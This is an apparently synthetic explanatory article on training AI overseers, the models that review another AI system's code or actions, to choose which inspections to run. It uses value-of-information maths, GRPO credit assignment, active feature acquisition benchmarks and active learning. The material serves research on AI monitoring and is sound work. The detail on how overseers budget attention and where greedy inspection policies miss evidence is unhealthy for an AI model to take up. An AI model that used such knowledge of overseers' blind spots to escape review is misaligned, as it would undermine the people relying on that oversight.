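# Training AI overseers to choose what to inspect: rewards based on the value of information

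## What an inspection is worth, and why it is hard to reward

An AI overseer is a model that examines and judges another AI system's work. It may review a program that a coding agent wrote, check whether an agent finished a task on a computer, or question another model to find out how it behaves. Its judgement can serve as a training reward for the system under review or decide whether finished work goes ahead. An overseer can rarely look at everything, so much of its skill lies in choosing what to look at and when to stop. Since the 1960s, decision theory has had a measure for such choices called the value of information, which is the improvement a decision-maker can expect from seeing a piece of evidence before deciding. Training a model to act on that measure is a newer and harder problem, because training data usually contain the right final answer but not the steps that should have led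 to it.

OpenAI trained a dedicated reviewer for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a body of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Most earlier automated reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding text. OpenAI's team let a GPT-5 model read the whole repository and run code, and it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. This access also gives the reviewer far more options when choosing what to inspect.

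The online essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the central difficulty is limited attention. People could eventually understand almost any single action of an AI system, but the system takes too many actions for them to spend long on each. The essay is about human labour, whereas inspection by an AI overseer takes computation and causes delay. When Trębacz and colleagues varied their reviewer's budget, it found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed even with a small budget, and extra budget mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. Recall fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people as the budget shrank. Their test set contained only bugs that humans had already found, so it cannot show whether longer inspection finds real bugs that people missed.

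### A change with more evidence than time

Suppose a coding agent submits a change to forty files. The overseer can open any of those files or the hundreds that depend on them, read the agent's logs, run existing tests or write new ones. Each act of gathering evidence is an inspection. The overseer has time for ten inspections before it must accept or reject the change.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) distinguishes acquiring missing evidence, transforming evidence already in hand to make its meaning clear, and probing a system to provoke a revealing response. For the code change, an overseer that only opens unread files is doing the first, but it could also compare the old and new versions of a function side by side or run the program on an awkward input.

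In training, the developers know whether each change was good or bad. They may have learned this from a hidden test suite, or because the change later broke something. But nobody has recorded which ten inspections would have been the right ones.

Suppose one change in ten is bad, accepting a bad change loses 10 hours of work to repairs, and rejecting a good one loses 2 hours. Without an inspection, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 hour from accepting and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 hours from rejecting, so the overseer accepts. It would switch to rejecting only if the chance of a bad change rose above one in six, where the two expected losses are equal.

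Test A flags 80% of bad changes and 10% of good ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 100 are bad, so A flags 80 bad changes and 90 good ones. Of these 170 flagged changes, 47% are bad, well above the one-in-six threshold for rejection, so the overseer rejects them. Rejecting the 90 good changes causes a loss of 90 × 2 = 180. The overseer accepts the rest, including the 20 bad changes that A missed, which adds a loss of 20 × 10 = 200. The total loss is 380, or 0.38 per change. Without the test the loss was 1 per change, so A is worth 0.62, compared with 1 for a perfect oracle.

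Test B flags 60% of bad changes and 40% of good ones. Of 1,000 changes, it flags 60 bad and 360 good, so a flagged change has a 14% chance of being bad. That is higher than the 10% the overseer started with but still below one in six. The overseer therefore accepts every change, flagged or not, as it would have without the test, so B is worth 0.

### Value and information

The general rule behind these sums goes back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work of 1961 and to Ronald Howard, who in 1966 worked out what a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn the lowest rival bid in advance. Let *b* be the overseer's belief, a probability for each possible state *s* of the case (here good or bad), and let ℓ(*s*, *a*) be the loss from verdict *a* when the truth is *s*. The best the overseer can do on its present belief is

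$$L(b) = \min_a \sum_s b(s)\,\ell(s,a).$$

An inspection *q* may produce various results *y*, each of which would move the belief to some new *b*<sub>*y*</sub>. The value of information is the present loss minus the average loss after the result is in:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = L(b) - \sum_y p(y \mid q)\,L(b_y).$$

An inspection's value can never fall below zero, because the overseer is free to ignore what it finds. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) write the same quantity with utilities instead of losses and subtract a cost *c* for each question. Their agent asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question's net value is positive.

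Trębacz and colleagues use a related calculation for when OpenAI's reviewer should report a bug. They want it to do so only when the probability that the finding is correct, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, exceeds the human effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. This calculation applies only after the reviewer has found a possible bug, so it doesn't help the reviewer choose which file to open first.

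Expected information gain measures something else, the average reduction in uncertainty that an inspection will bring. The statistician Dennis Lindley defined it in 1956, as the textbook chapter *Reference posterior distributions* records, and within a decade RAND's *Information theory and alternate hypothesis tests* (1966) had used his concept to analyse tests that collect evidence in sequence. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for two possibilities runs from 0 bits, when the answer is certain, to 1 bit, when the odds are even:

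$$H(b) = -\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s), \qquad \mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_y p(y \mid q)\,H(b_y).$$

This formula uses only beliefs, not losses. That makes it convenient when nobody can estimate the losses from a mistake, but it also means the formula doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. The overseer begins with 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Test A removes 0.163 bits on average. Test B removes about 0.01 bits, so the formula gives it a small positive value even though it never changes the verdict.

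The two measures can even rank tests in opposite orders. Test C catches only one in fifty bad changes and never flags a good one. It carries fewer bits than Test B but is worth more, at 0.02, because each flag leads the overseer to reject a bad change it would otherwise have accepted.

| Test | Flags bad changes | Flags good changes | Expected information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
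| A | 80% | 10% | 0.163 | 0.62 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0.011 | 0 |
| C | 2% | 0% | 0.007 | 0.02 |

If the loss from accepting a bad change is 15 instead of 10, the break-even chance drops to about 12%. A flag from Test B now leads the overseer to reject the change, so B is worth 0.18, even though its information gain is the same as before.

Information gain is also an average, so a single useful result can increase uncertainty. When Test A flags a change, the chance that the change is bad rises from 10% to 47%, and the overseer's uncertainty rises from 0.469 bits to almost 1 bit. The flag is useful because it changes the overseer's verdict, but a reward for lower uncertainty after each step would penalize that result.

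*From Questions to Decisions*, a benchmark from November 2026, scores agents in a way that separates the value of information from its amount. An agent has to make a plan while only a human operator knows some of the facts. The benchmark states each decision as an optimization problem, so a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan. It also includes control facts that don't change the plan, so an agent that asks about everything gathers plenty of information that has no bearing on its decision. The solver can compute exact values because it has the whole problem. No such solver exists for an ordinary code change, so somebody has to estimate the value of inspecting each file.

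By Blackwell's theorem, one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever the stakes, exactly when adding random noise to the stronger source's results could reproduce the weaker one's. Blackwell (1951) proved this equivalence in *Comparison of Experiments* for cases with two possible states, which covers a change that is either good or bad.

Test A beats Test B in this sense, because anyone who has A's result can imitate B by flagging the change with probability 66% if A flagged it and 37% if A did not. So nobody should prefer B to A, however bad each kind of mistake is for them. Neither A nor C beats the other in this sense. A maintainer who loses 100 by rejecting a good change would never act on a flag from A, which is wrong more than half the time, but would act on one from C.

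With only two states, as Blackwell (1953) notes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, the comparison comes down to two kinds of error, missed bad changes and false alarms. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* credits Morris DeGroot with an equivalent form of the theorem, in which the better source reduces expected uncertainty at least as much under every concave measure of uncertainty. Entropy is only one such measure, so a higher score in bits does not prove that a test is better, although a better test always scores at least as high. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, found no universal agreement on what counts as a valid measure of the information in an experiment.

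### When a worthless test is worth running

Value of information, too, can underrate a check if the overseer looks only one step ahead. Suppose a second check is exactly as good as Test B, and its errors are independent of B's. Each check alone is worth 0, but the two together are worth 0.072, because if both flag a change, the chance that it is bad reaches 20%. That is above the threshold of one in six, so the overseer should reject the change.

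If each check carries a penalty of 0.03, a sensible overseer runs B and then runs the second check only if B raises a flag, which happens 42% of the time. The average penalty is about 0.043, less than the benefit of 0.072. An overseer that considers only the value of the next inspection calculates a net value of −0.03 and inspects nothing. This overseer is myopic, meaning that it picks the inspection that looks best now and ignores what that inspection makes possible later. The stopping rule that Dong and colleagues use is also myopic, since it simulates one question and its answers at a time.

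Information gain does better here because it gives the first run of B a small positive score, so a reward based on it would at least reward the step that makes the second run useful. But it would also reward B even when no second run is available. A training signal built on any of these measures inherits that measure's faults. Which fault does more harm depends on whether the evidence in a given job tends to settle questions with a single check or to accumulate over several.

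Even the myopic calculation takes work. Dong and colleagues prompt a language model to assign probabilities to the possibilities, imagine each answer to each candidate question, and then re-estimate the probabilities. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without any training. That is good evidence that the principle works when there are a few closed questions to choose from. But the method relies on the model's own stated probabilities, so an overseer with badly calibrated beliefs will compute the wrong values.

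The amount of computation also grows quickly. Ten candidate inspections with two possible results each require twenty imagined updates before every step, and looking two steps ahead requires several hundred. Training is appealing because the heavy calculation, or a lot of trial and error in its place, can happen once during training. The trained overseer can then choose well without repeating it.

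### Learning from a verdict

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train an overseer to choose inspections. The overseer is a policy, a rule that picks the next action based on everything seen so far. Here the policy is a language model, and its actions are inspections followed by a verdict. An episode is one complete run from the first inspection to the verdict. In the simplest set-up, the overseer receives a single outcome reward at the end of the episode, for instance 1 if the verdict matches the ground truth and 0 otherwise.

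A raw reward is hard to interpret by itself, because a correct verdict on an easy change takes little skill. Training methods therefore use an advantage, which measures how much better an episode did than some baseline. They make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

Older methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) train a second network to predict the reward and use its prediction as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It drops the second network and runs the policy several times on the same task. The average reward of that group becomes the baseline. For episode *i* with reward *R*<sub>*i*</sub>, the advantage is

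$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

Every token the model wrote in episode *i* receives this same number. Another term keeps the new policy from drifting too far from a reference model.

Apart from the problem of assigning credit, the outcome reward itself has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the overseer earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If it accepts everything, it is right on 90% of changes. If it runs Test A and rejects whatever A flags, it catches 80 bad changes per thousand but wrongly rejects 90 good ones, so its accuracy falls to 89%. This reward therefore ranks the best available inspection slightly below no inspection. Yet Test A saves money, because the mistakes it prevents are five times as expensive as the ones it causes. The outcome reward has to include these costs, which are 10 for accepting a bad change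 and 2 for rejecting a good one.

GRPO can remove the difference in stakes from the training signal. The overseer reviews the same change in every episode of a group, so if the change is bad, the reward is either 0 for rejecting it or −10 for accepting it. Dividing by the standard deviation then produces the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0 would. Developers who want the ratio of 10 to 2 to affect training must leave out that division or give bad changes more weight in some other way.

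### One score for ten inspections

Suppose an overseer reviews the same bad change in eight episodes, makes ten inspections in each, and correctly rejects the change in three. With a reward of 1 for a correct rejection and 0 otherwise, the group average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.52. Each successful episode gets an advantage of about 1.21, and each failed one gets about −0.72.

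In one of the successes, the overseer read the licence file, opened eight modules that the change never touched, reread the change description, and rejected the change on a hunch. All ten inspections receive +1.21, so the overseer becomes more likely to read licence files. In one of the failures, it ran Test A first. Test A misses one in five bad changes, including this one, so it found nothing and the overseer accepted the change. Test A was the right test to run, but it receives −0.72, the same as the other nine inspections, and the overseer becomes less likely to run it.

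This is the problem of credit assignment, working out which earlier steps caused a later success or failure. Marvin Minsky asked in 1961, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" (quoted in Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*). *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same flaw in GRPO, which gives every turn in an episode the same credit and so rewards harmful turns in successful episodes and penalizes useful turns in failed ones.

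The baseline is also the same for every step. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that GRPO compares each step with the average result from the starting position, even though the expected result changes during the episode. Once Test A has flagged a change, the overseer's position is quite different from its starting one, but its tenth inspection is still compared with the same baseline as its first.

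When every episode in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives no training signal about the task. This is common early in training. Fan and colleagues trained a small language model on household tasks in a text-based simulation and on a simulated shopping site. In the first round, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and on 14 of 16 shopping tasks. The problem can be worse for an overseer that begins by accepting every change. All eight of its attempts are right when the change is good and wrong when it is bad, so the rewards in every group are equal and training gives no signal that inspecting would help.

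An outcome reward is still right on average, because over enough episodes a useful inspection turns up more often in successes than in failures, and the accidental credit cancels out. But training takes more episodes, and each one requires a full run of inspections. Signals for single steps can reduce the number of episodes needed. In the mathematics experiments in *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO did better with a score for each reasoning step than with one score at the end. Fan and colleagues had a separate model estimate whether each step had made progress and added its estimates to the GRPO advantage; success on the household tasks in familiar rooms rose from 66% to 90%. Zhong and colleagues used a judge that labelled each turn for progress, use of known facts and compliance with the task's rules. Their method beat plain GRPO by an average of 4.1 points with a model of 4 billion parameters and 9.9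 points with one of 9 billion.

These large gains come from agents carrying out tasks, where progress is fairly easy to see. An overseer's progress is harder to judge. Opening a file and finding nothing wrong may be a necessary part of a careful review or a waste of time, and the two look alike from outside. A poorly designed step reward can also teach the wrong habit. On the shopping site, Fan and colleagues found that searching scored well above average, while choosing options and buying scored below it because the untrained agent did them badly. Comparing all steps with one another would have taught the agent to search more and buy less, so they compared each step only with others of the same kind. The equivalent failure in an overseer would be to keep opening files and put off its verdict.

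A reward scheme for inspections must reward evidence that improves the verdict, without rewarding mere activity or penalizing a good test for an unlucky result. Three areas of research help with parts of this problem. Active learning, a branch of machine learning, studies which cases are most worth labeling when true labels are scarce. Bayesian experimental design chooses an experiment before any data arrive by averaging over the results it might produce, as the formulas for value and information gain do. Research on credit assignment in reinforcement learning studies how to divide a delayed reward among the actions that led to it.

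## Paying for measurements before a diagnosis

Machine learning researchers have long studied a simpler version of the overseer's problem, called active feature acquisition. For example, a diagnostic system starts out knowing little or nothing about a patient. It can order tests such as blood tests and scans one at a time, paying for each and seeing the result before choosing the next, until it stops and names a class such as "diabetic". Training records contain the correct class and usually every measurement, but nobody has marked which measurements were worth ordering. The overseer's inspections correspond to the tests and its verdict to the diagnosis, but its list of possible inspections is much longer and less well defined.

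Choosing measurements one at a time, using earlier results, can greatly reduce the number needed. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) gives the example of one measurement that reveals which of many others matters in a given case. An adaptive system needs only that measurement and the one it identifies, whereas a fixed checklist would have to include all of them.

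### A price on every measurement

Shim, Hwang and Yang (2018), in *Why Pay More When You Can Pay Less*, trained a classifier *f* and a buying policy π together, to minimize one sum over *N* training cases:

$$\min_{f,\pi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x^{(i)},z^{(i)}),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\sum_j c_j\,z_j^{(i)}\Big].$$

Here *z*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if the policy bought measurement *j* for that case and 0 otherwise, and *c*<sub>*j*</sub> is the measurement's price. The classifier receives only the measurements the policy bought. The loss 𝓛 grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the true class *y*.

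To turn this into a reinforcement learning problem, Shim and colleagues gave the policy a reward of −*c*<sub>*j*</sub> for each measurement it took and −𝓛 when it stopped. These rewards add up to the negative of the expression in brackets, so the policy with the highest total reward also minimizes the objective.

They tried it on a synthetic task called CUBE, with eight classes and 20 measurements. Ten of the measurements are pure noise, and each class leaves its mark on three of the other ten. Every measurement cost 0.05. In one test episode the true class was 8. The policy first bought the seventh measurement, which made classes 6 and 7 unlikely. The third measurement then counted against classes 1, 2 and 3, and the fifth against 4 and 5. Taking the loss as the negative natural logarithm of the true class's probability, the running totals were:

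| Measurements bought | Probability of the true class | Loss if it stopped here | Price paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 2.10 | 0.00 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 16.9% | 1.78 | 0.05 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 37.3% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The policy stopped after the third purchase. It could not see the true class, but if the classifier's probabilities were accurate, the expected remaining loss was at most about 0.04, so even a measurement certain to identify the class would not have been worth 0.05. In another episode, the policy stopped after buying only the seventh measurement, which was so high that only class 5 was plausible.

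The policy learned both stopping points without labels marking them as correct. It used Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward from each available action. For stopping, that reward is minus the expected loss on the present evidence. For a measurement, it is the value of the best action afterwards, minus the measurement's price. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so it stops when no measurement seems likely to be worth its price. Each action gets its own estimate, whereas GRPO gives every step in an episode the same score.

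The classifier learns alongside the policy. Early in training, it may misdiagnose a case that a better classifier could get right from the same measurements, and the policy would then learn to keep taking more. Shim and colleagues therefore waited to compute the reward for stopping until they drew the episode from memory for a training update, so that they could use the latest classifier.

On CUBE, the trained system reached 95.8% accuracy with an average of 4.87 measurements, while a classifier given all 20 reached 96.98%. On hospital records from intensive care, the system predicted deaths almost as well from about five measurements as a classifier did from about 27. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died was rated at higher risk than one who survived, was 0.81 for the system and 0.816 for the classifier. For predicting whether a patient was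 recovering from surgery, the same reduction in measurements lowered the area under the curve from 0.725 to 0.67.

An overseer trained this way could develop two faults that appeared in these experiments. When two classes were nearly impossible to tell apart, the policy sometimes took all 20 measurements, because stopping meant an immediate expected loss and the network overestimated the value of further evidence. An overseer might likewise use its whole budget on a change that no available test can settle. The other fault appeared in two rival designs in which the policy also chose the class as one of its actions. On the hospital data, where one outcome was much more common, they simply learned to predict that outcome. Shim and colleagues avoided this with a separate classifier and a loss that gave the rarer outcome more weight.

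### Glimpses

Image models had already learned where to look from the final label alone. In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained a network to view an image through a series of small glimpses, sharp in the centre and blurred around it. On digits hidden among clutter, it took six glimpses and learned to skip empty or noisy areas and look around the digit. *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (2015), by Ba, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, explains the principle. Without labels for where to look, it treats the best locations as those that most reliably lead to the correct category.

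These networks took the same number of glimpses on every image. Shim and colleagues adapted the 2014 design to a noisier version of CUBE and added a stop action and a penalty for measurements. The original was right 84.9% of the time with exactly eight measurements per case. The version with the penalty was right 85.4% of the time with an average of 6.77, because it could stop early on easy cases. A fixed ten measurements gave 86.7%, so the version with the penalty used fewer measurements but was somewhat less accurate.

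### Buying for the next step or for the whole episode

Aronsson and colleagues write the best total reward available from a belief *b*, with at most *k* purchases left, as a recursion:

$$V_k(b)=\max\Big\{V_0(b),\ \max_a\big[-c_a+\mathbb{E}\,V_{k-1}(b_a)\big]\Big\}.$$

*V*<sub>0</sub>(*b*) is the reward for stopping now, and *b*<sub>*a*</sub> is the belief after seeing measurement *a*. With the logarithmic loss used above, *V*<sub>0</sub>(*b*) is minus the entropy of *b*. If only one purchase is left, buying *a* beats stopping exactly when its expected information gain exceeds its price. For this loss, then, expected information gain and the value of information are the same.

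Greedy policies apply this one-step rule repeatedly, each time buying the measurement with the highest expected information gain about the class, or the highest expected gain per unit of price. Reinforcement learning instead aims to solve the whole recursion. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as the most common approach in the field.

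Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Active Feature Acquisition*, point out that greedy policies overlook measurements that are informative only as a set, and must recalculate every candidate's score after each measurement. A policy trained on whole episodes can find such sets, but it is penalized for each measurement and gets feedback on its prediction only at the end, so the credit assignment problem returns. Their system adds a reward after each measurement, equal to the resulting drop in entropy. If later rewards count in full, these added rewards sum to the total drop between the first belief and the last, so a longer route to the same final belief earns nothing extra. But a measurement that helps only later still gets no immediate reward.

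They also sorted the measurements into groups to reduce the number of options. The policy picks a group and then a measurement inside it. An overseer could do the same with folders and files. With 40 files in eight folders of five, it would choose among eight folders and then five files, rather than among all 40 files.

### Two files that are worthless apart

Suppose a coding agent has changed two files. One contains a function that returns a distance in either metres or feet. The other calls that function and expects metres or feet. All four combinations are equally likely, and the change is bad exactly when the units differ, a relation called exclusive-or.

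Before any inspection, the change has a 50% chance of being bad. If the overseer opens the first file and finds metres, the chance is still 50%, because the second file is as likely to expect feet as metres. The same is true if it opens the second file first. Each file alone gives 0 bits of information about whether the change is bad, but the two together give 1 bit, which is enough to decide.

Now suppose opening each file carries a penalty of 0.05. A greedy overseer calculates a net gain of −0.05 for either file, opens neither, and is left with an expected loss of 0.69. An overseer that plans two steps ahead opens both, for a total penalty of 0.10, and reduces its expected loss to zero. Information gain gives the first file a score of zero here, whereas it gave the first check a small positive score in the earlier example of two weak checks.

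A greedy overseer does no better if it must use a fixed budget, because it can use an inspection on weak evidence. For example, an automatic style checker whose warnings match the truth 60% of the time provides 0.029 bits of information. With this checker available and a budget of two inspections, the greedy overseer runs the checker first. Its accuracy then stays at 60% whichever file it opens next, while opening both files would have made it certain.

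Li, Bouma and Dhali (2026), in *When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?*, tested a simple remedy. Their policy scores pairs of measurements as well as single ones, and if a pair scores best, it takes one measurement from that pair. On synthetic data with an exclusive-or pair that cost 6 in total, the policy was 7.7 percentage points ahead of the average of three rivals with a budget of 8. With budgets of 3 and 5, it was more than 5 points behind because it started pairs that it could not finish within the budget. When they barred it from starting such pairs, it led by more than 6 points at both budgets.

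They found statistical evidence of similar interactions in intensive-care records. In one half of the patients, 51 pairs showed this evidence, and 36 of them showed it again in the other half. But removing the pair scores made no real difference to the policy's results on those records, and pair scores contributed little on most of the real datasets they tried. This suggests that a policy can often do well without looking for evidence that matters only in combination.

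A greedy rule can also work when one of the measurements starts with a score of zero. Suppose that either a bug or a server outage could make a test fail. The server's status reveals nothing about the bug until the test is known to have failed, and then it matters a great deal. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proves that a greedy rule handles this pattern in the right order. The rule checks the test result first because it has a positive score from the start, and the server's status becomes worth checking only after that. Greedy rules can fail when the necessary first measurement has no value of its own, as in the exclusive-or case.

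### AFABench and a task built to defeat greedy policies

Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AFABench*, built the first standard benchmark for these methods. Its first version compared ten of them:

- three greedy methods, called EDDI, GDFS and DIME
- four trained by reinforcement learning, namely JAFA (the method of Shim and colleagues), OL and two variants of ODIN
- AACO, which searches over sets of measurements by looking at similar past cases
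- two fixed checklists that use the same measurements for everyone

The real datasets covered handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, diabetes, deaths in intensive care and particle physics. For the images, each pixel counted as a measurement. In the main comparison, every method was allowed the same number of measurements and used the same classifier for its final answer.

Schütz and colleagues also designed a synthetic task, CUBE-NM, in which a good policy has to start with a measurement that has no immediate value. The measurements come in *n* blocks of ten, and only one block, which varies from case to case, contains information about the class. A separate context measurement identifies that block but gives no information about the class by itself. A code review has this structure if a configuration file determines which of several modules will run.

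They proved how much this costs a greedy policy when the data contain no noise and the policy must continue until it is certain. The best policy buys the context measurement and then needs 2.25 more on average inside the right block, for a total of 3.25 however many blocks there are. The greedy policy gives the context measurement a score of zero, while measurements in the blocks have positive scores. It therefore picks one position, such as the fourth, and tests that position in block after block until it finds a telling value or runs out of blocks. With three blocks this first stage alone takes 2.625 purchases on average. Over the whole case, its expected number of purchases is

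$$\frac{13(2n+1)}{16}.$$

| Blocks | Best policy, average | Greedy policy, average | Best policy, worst case | Greedy policy, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.25 | 4.06 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 5.69 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 17.06 | 4 | 30 |

The proof shows that a better policy exists, but training may not find it. The benchmark's first version tested a noisy two-block form of the task, which was called AFAContext at the time. OL and the variant of ODIN trained directly on the data clearly beat every other method. All the greedy methods did badly, and so did AACO, although it evaluates whole sets of measurements. JAFA fell well short of the two leaders, even though reinforcement learning on whole episodes should in principle find the context measurement.

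JAFA received its reward for accuracy only at the end of the episode, while ODIN and OL received a reward after every measurement. ODIN's reward depended on the classifier's performance, and OL's depended on how far the measurement moved the classifier's prediction. The benchmark results fit the argument that more frequent rewards make learning easier, but they do not isolate the effect of the reward because the methods differ in other ways too.

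More frequent rewards also carry risks. Schütz and colleagues warn that ODIN's reward may push a policy back towards myopic choices, since it favours measurements that help immediately. OL's reward doesn't depend on whether the prediction moved towards the truth. It is also never negative, so the policy has no reason to stop early, and the researchers left OL out of their tests with a price on each measurement. An overseer trained with OL's reward would gain from any evidence that changed its judgement, even if the new judgement was less accurate.

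The ranking reversed on the real datasets. GDFS and DIME were consistently among the best, with a large lead on the two image datasets, while most of the policies that look further ahead did relatively poorly. One of the fixed checklists was among the top performers on the diabetes, intensive care and particle physics datasets, where choosing measurements separately for each patient or particle seems to help little. Schütz and colleagues suggest that looking ahead doesn't help on many real datasets, and that policies that look ahead are harder to train. The failures on AFAContext support the second explanation, because looking ahead certainly helps there.

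Reinforcement learning was also slow to train. JAFA took about 13,500 seconds on average, compared with 1,700 for DIME and 270 for the better checklist. AACO needed only 10 seconds of preparation but took about 15,700 seconds to evaluate, while most trained methods took around 20. Such a search can be done in advance, during training, and a later version of the benchmark includes a network trained to copy AACO's choices.

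A trained policy may also depend on its training budget. On the clothing images, JAFA's accuracy after ten measurements was about 55% when it had trained with a budget of ten, but only about 45% when it had trained with a budget of 30. A policy trained for long episodes can leave useful measurements until later, so an overseer trained for long reviews could do badly if a review is cut short.

### Looking ahead without reinforcement learning

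Feng, Li and Li (2026), in *BRiG-AFA*, used ordinary supervised learning to look ahead. They first trained a classifier and froze it. They then trained a network *Q*<sub>1</sub> to predict the classifier's loss after one more measurement, which they could compute because the training records were complete. The next network, *Q*<sub>2</sub>, learned to predict the loss after two purchases, on the assumption that *Q*<sub>1</sub> would choose the second. In general, the training target for measurement *a* with *r* purchases left is

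$$T_r(a)=\min_{a'}Q_{r-1}(a'),$$

where *Q*<sub>*r*−1</sub> already takes the result of *a* into account. This works backwards through the recursion one budget at a time.

They compared this with a greedy policy that used *Q*<sub>1</sub> at every step, with the same classifier and inputs. This comparison isolates the effect of looking ahead better than AFABench does. On their own 12-measurement task, also named CUBE-NM, looking ahead raised accuracy from 64.1% to 69.0% with two measurements and from 68.8% to 73.1% with three. On clothing images with 20 candidate pixels, it raised accuracy from 39.6% to 49.8% with four pixels. On the particle data, it lowered accuracy by up to one percentage point with two and four measurements and raised it by about one point with eight and sixteen.

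The look-ahead policy's gain on the clothing images looks less impressive because the greedy policy it beat was hardly better than random choice, another of their baselines. Averaged over five budgets, the greedy policy scored 52.6% and random choice scored 52.4%. They did not run GDFS or DIME, the strongest greedy methods in AFABench. Their results show that supervised training can teach a policy to look ahead, but not that such a policy would beat a good greedy one on real data.

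### When past records are incomplete

Most of these experiments use complete training records, but hospital records are incomplete because doctors order only some tests. If a new policy selects a scan that a patient never had, the records contain no result for it.

von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings*, study how to estimate such a policy's performance before anyone uses it. One can replay each record, let the policy choose measurements, and block any choice whose result is missing. Blocking alone produces a biased estimate, however, because the policy has to act differently from how it would act with a real patient. Filling the gaps with average values also introduces bias.

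One correction is to give more weight to records that were less likely to contain the required measurement. Suppose an overseer's policy always runs a slow test. In 200 past reviews, people ran that test on 80 of 100 changes to core modules and on 20 of 100 other changes. With the test result, the overseer's verdict is wrong on 15% of core changes and 5% of the others, so its true error rate is 10%. In the 100 reviews with a test result, it makes 12 errors on core changes and 1 on the others. This gives an error rate of 13%, which is too high because core changes are overrepresented in those reviews. Weighting each core review by 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each of the others by 1/0.2 = 5 gives 15 + 5 = 20 weighted errors out of 200, which is the correct 10%.

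An alternative is to train a model that predicts the policy's eventual cost from the evidence so far. Von Kleist and colleagues also combine the two methods in an estimator that converges on the right answer as long as either the weights or the predictive model is correct.

All this rests on assumptions about the records. The simple weighting works if the reason for a missing measurement depends only on facts that every record contains, such as which module a change touched. If reviewers ran the slow test because of a suspicion they never wrote down, the analysis needs further methods for missing data. No weighting can help if nobody ever ran the test on some type of change. Measuring must also leave the case unchanged. Reading a saved file does, but running a command on a live system or questioning a language model may change what later inspections find.

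Policies can also be trained on incomplete records. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) describes a policy that can't choose missing measurements during training and learns to choose the most informative of those available. Its choices remain the best when every measurement is available, provided that the ranking of measurements doesn't depend on which ones were missing.

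## Tax audits: choosing which cases get a true verdict

The training records in the measurement experiments always contained the right diagnosis. A tax authority, however, learns what a person owed only by auditing their return, and it can audit only a small fraction of returns. Developers of an AI overseer face the same limit when ground truth has to come from a human expert who can study perhaps 100 code changes out of 1,000. They must choose which cases to examine, rather than which measurements to take within a case, and their choice determines what the overseer can learn from.

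Choosing which cases get a true verdict is an active learning problem. A label here is the true verdict on one case, and the pool is the set of cases not yet labeled. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) considers a selection rule helpful if the model reaches its learning objective with fewer labels than random sampling would need.

### Three rules for choosing a case

Uncertainty sampling, which *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits to Lewis and Gale (1994), picks the case *x* whose label *y* the model is least able to predict from the labels 𝒟 it already has:

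$$x^*=\arg\max_x H[y\mid x,\mathcal{D}].$$

With two possible verdicts, this is the case whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. But some cases are unpredictable for everyone. Suppose an overseer gives two changes a 50% chance of being bad. The first depends on a component that fails at random half the time. The second gets 50% because half of the plausible versions of the overseer predict 95% and the other half predict 5%. Labelling the second change would show which versions are right, while labelling the first would teach the overseer almost nothing.

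Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a rule that tells these cases apart. They called it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. It scores a case by the mutual information between its label and the model's parameters θ:

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x)=H[y\mid x,\mathcal{D}]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})}\,H[y\mid x,\theta].$$

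The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the versions' individual predictions. The first change scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The second scores 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits, because every version is confident but they disagree.

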